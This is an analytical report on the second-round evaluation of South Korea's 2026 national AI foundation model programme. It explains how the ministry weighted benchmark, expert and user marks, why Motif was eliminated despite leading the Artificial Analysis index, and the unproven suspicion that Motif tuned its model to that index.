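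On 15 January the ministry removed two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in the first round instead of one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Lee Seung-hyun (2026), in *[시론] 독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, connects Naver's exit with a dispute over building "from scratch", which means training a model without starting from somebody else's. In February the ministry gave one of the empty places to Motif, which has about 30 employees and had missed selection in 2025.

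The ministry also changed the benchmarks between rounds. The first round combined tests the teams had agreed on with others proposed by individual teams, and LG led with 33.6 marks out of 40. Seo (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*, notes that LG scored lowest of the four on the international index the ministry used in round two. LG had a new model by then and faced a new rival, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the change of tests may well have contributed to its fall.

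### How the ministry allotted the marks

Benchmarks accounted for 40 of the 100 marks in the second round, and 25 of those came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, a private company in San Francisco, runs the tests itself instead of relying on developers' figures. The version used in August combined nine tests. Agent tasks, such as office work and using software tools at a bank, made up 34 per cent of the index. Coding and scientific reasoning made up 24 per cent each, and general abilities, including factual knowledge and understanding long texts, made up the remaining 18 per cent.

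The remaining 15 benchmark marks came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body. Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026) lists the test's seven areas as mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following.

Ten outside experts awarded up to 35 marks. They read the teams' documents and questioned the teams about their strategy, achievements, plans and likely contribution to Korea's AI industry. The ministry discarded the highest and lowest marks and averaged the rest.

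Users awarded the last 25 marks after trying the models and rating them from 1 to 5. A group of 49 professional users, some from AI start-ups, awarded 15 of these marks, and a citizens' panel awarded the other 10. About 1,400 people applied to join the panel. The ministry chose 200 at random, and 185 took part.

### The decision of 18 August

The ministry announced on 18 August 2026 that SK Telecom, Upstage and LG would continue and Motif would not. Lee's column, published the next morning, dates the announcement to "yesterday (19th)". This must be a slip, because *Reason for AAII No. 1 Motif's Elimination* (Kim, 2026) had reported the briefing by lunchtime on the 18th.

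At first the ministry published only the average mark in each category and the gap between first and last place. Two days later it named the leader in each category. Motif initially accepted its elimination but filed a formal objection on 27 August, and the other teams agreed to full disclosure. The ministry published the marks that evening, and *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순* (Choi, Ahn and Seo, 2026) reports them in full.

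| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the index | 100 | 35 | 37 | 31 | 47 |
| Benchmark marks | 40 | 22.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 24.6 |
| Expert marks | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| User marks | 25 | 19.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 14.1 |
| Total marks | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

### How Motif's lead disappeared

Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, assume that the ministry converted index scores in simple proportion, with each point worth a quarter of a mark, and get 11.75 marks for Motif, 9.25 for Upstage, 8.75 for SK Telecom and 7.75 for LG. The assumption is almost certainly right, since Motif's published mark was 11.9 and some reports give its unrounded index score as 47.4, a quarter of which is 11.85.

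Motif's advantage on the index was therefore worth 2.5 marks against Upstage, 3 against SK Telecom and 4 against LG. Experts and users awarded up to 60 marks, so a rival could cancel that advantage by outscoring Motif by 4 to 7 per cent of those marks. The actual leads were larger. Upstage led Motif by 6.0 marks, and SK Telecom and LG each led it by 7.2.

Without the users' 25 marks, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The vice minister, Ryu Je-myeong, said that it was hard to call any single item decisive and that the citizens' panel had not affected the outcome. He was right about the citizens, because the professional users' marks were enough to put Motif last without them, by 1.3 marks. The citizens' 10 marks would also have been enough without the professional users' marks, but by only 0.3.

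A category's influence on the result depends on how far apart the teams' marks are, so its maximum mark is a poor guide. The NIA test was worth up to 15 marks and teams averaged 87 per cent of that, but only 0.7 marks separated the best team from the worst, so the test had almost no effect on the result. User marks had the widest spread of any category, at 5.0 marks.

How the ministry converted index scores into marks mattered just as much. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the world's leading model, Claude Opus 5, at 63 that month, so even that model would have earned only about 16 of the 25 marks. If the ministry had instead given the best Korean model all 25 marks and scaled the others to match, Motif would have finished third with about 78.9 and LG last with about 77.7. Under the method the ministry used, Motif would have overtaken LG only if the index had been worth about 38 of the 100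 marks, with all other categories reduced in proportion.

Critics complained that a gap of 16 points out of 100 between Motif and LG had shrunk to 4 out of 25. Both gaps are 16 per cent of the maximum, so the conversion itself lost nothing. In a second column, *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026), Lee defends the smaller gap as a correction for the uncertainty of the index. This isn't convincing either, because dividing every score by four reduces a reliable difference just as much as an unreliable one.

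### English tests and Korean offices

Lee's better argument is that the index measures too little of what Korea needs. Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English. It doesn't test Korean administrative language, connections to a company's databases, or how well a service performs when many people use it at once. Motif came last on the state's test, which does include Korean.

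That last point is weaker than it sounds. Motif scored 12.7 out of 15 on the NIA test, and the leader scored 13.4. The test covers seven areas, including Korean, and the published marks don't separate them, so the 0.7-mark gap may come from mathematics or safety.

Lee also sees little public evidence that large commercial services use Motif's model, whereas the three surviving teams had shown, or at least planned, a route from model to product. SK Telecom already runs services for very many people. This matters if the state wants models that offices will soon use, but the programme had admitted Motif only six months earlier. Ahn Kwang-seop (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 독파모 2차평가 눈앞...무엇을 '평가' 해야 하나*, notes that Koreans seldom encounter any domestic model in the services they use every day. He adds that the public test version of Motif's model had a non-commercial research licence, while LG and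 SK Telecom had released theirs for commercial use. Few businesses could have adopted Motif's model under that licence, however good it was.

### Whether the experts favoured established firms

The expert marks are the easiest to dispute. Some of the experts' 35 marks depended on a team's plans and its expected effect on the industry, and the ministry had raised the marks for practical usefulness from 10 to 15. A telecoms company can promise more on both counts than a firm of 30 people. Motif said the experts asked whether it led a consortium and whether foreign investors held voting shares. It wanted to know how the answers affected its mark.

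But Upstage is also a start-up, and the experts gave it 29.1 marks, 0.4 fewer than LG, so size alone doesn't explain any preference they had for firms with partners and customers. The expert marks didn't decide the outcome either. Without them, Motif would have come last by 0.8 marks, and with LG's expert mark it would have reached only 68.2, below LG's total. Lee, who supports the result, concedes that ten people are too few to control 35 marks and that nobody can reproduce their judgement.

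The ministry says it settled the criteria with all four teams over several meetings and that none objected to the final version. This answers the charge that it changed the rules to suit a favourite, but it doesn't make the rules good. Its handling of Motif's objection was worse. In a six-page document, Motif asked for the detailed marks, the conversion method and the grounds for the expert and user ratings. Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Despite Issuing a 6-Page Statement*, reports that on 10 September the responsible agency replied with one word, "Dismissed". By then the ministry had published the marks, but not the experts' individual marks or their reasons.

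### The suspicion of tuning

Before the decision, some people suspected that Motif had tuned its model to the index, a practice Koreans call "benchmaxing". Every team has a reason to do this, because the index is public and carries 25 marks. Lee writes that Motif had bought a dataset related to the index. The company said it had done no separate training to raise its score, and nobody has established any misconduct.

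The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, where a model does well on the test questions but not on similar new ones. The ministry's experts found no unfair technical help either, and Ryu said the suspicion had not affected the marks. Artificial Analysis knows its tests better than anyone, but it also has a reputation to protect, and its findings don't rule out training on similar tasks. An outsider could check for this using new questions of the same kind.

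Ahn's comparison of the teams' technical reports gives a good reason to use an outside tester. He found several cases where two teams had independently tested the same foreign model, and their results agreed to within a point. But one Chinese developer published a score of 31.0 for its model on a difficult test, while SK Telecom measured 28.0. Companies' scores for their own models deserve less trust than scores from somebody else, and on the index the same tester scored all four Korean teams.

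### What nobody measured

Motif's low user ratings are unlikely to be due to chance. If the marks were proportional to the average rating, professional users rated Motif about 2.8 out of 5 and LG about 3.8, while citizens rated them about 2.9 and 3.8. With a typical spread of one point between raters, the standard error of each average would be about 0.14 for the 49 professionals and 0.07 for the 185 citizens.

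The reasons for those ratings are much less clear. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, notes that usability depends on the interface and external tools as well as the model (Seo, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). Motif's model may have been worse at ordinary Korean requests, or the model may have been good but the chat page clumsy. The ministry also filtered out some extreme or one-sided ratings and hasn't published the rule it used.

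A rating measures whether people liked a model, not whether it helped them. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down. Nobody has measured whether Koreans complete more work or make fewer mistakes with SK Telecom's model than with Motif's, so it is unclear from this case whether the index or the users identified the better model.

The ministry could have learned a good deal at little extra cost by randomly assigning each volunteer to one of the four models, setting everyone the same realistic tasks in Korean, and having graders mark the results without knowing which model each person had used. The 1,400 applicants would have made four groups of 350, close to the 400 per group needed to detect a rise in the success rate from 45 to 55 per cent.

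### Plans for the third round

The third evaluation is due in February 2027, according to Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*, and will narrow the remaining three teams to two. Motif has said it won't return. The ministry was still discussing the criteria with the teams in October. Academics have urged it to use a wider range of benchmarks and to replace impressions of usability with measurements such as response time, running costs and success on set tasks.

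Artificial Analysis has also since updated its index to version 5.0.1, which consists mostly of new or revised tests. This makes tuning models to the tests harder, but it means that a team's February score can't be used to measure how much its model has improved since August.

The government has decided that this kind of contest won't produce a frontier model. Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*, reports plans for a separate project with about 4.7 trillion won of public investment, nearly nine times the existing programme's budget, and matching private money. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and set the leading Chinese models as the target. He wants start-ups to have a fair chance of taking part, but the government has not yet decided how to choose the companies.
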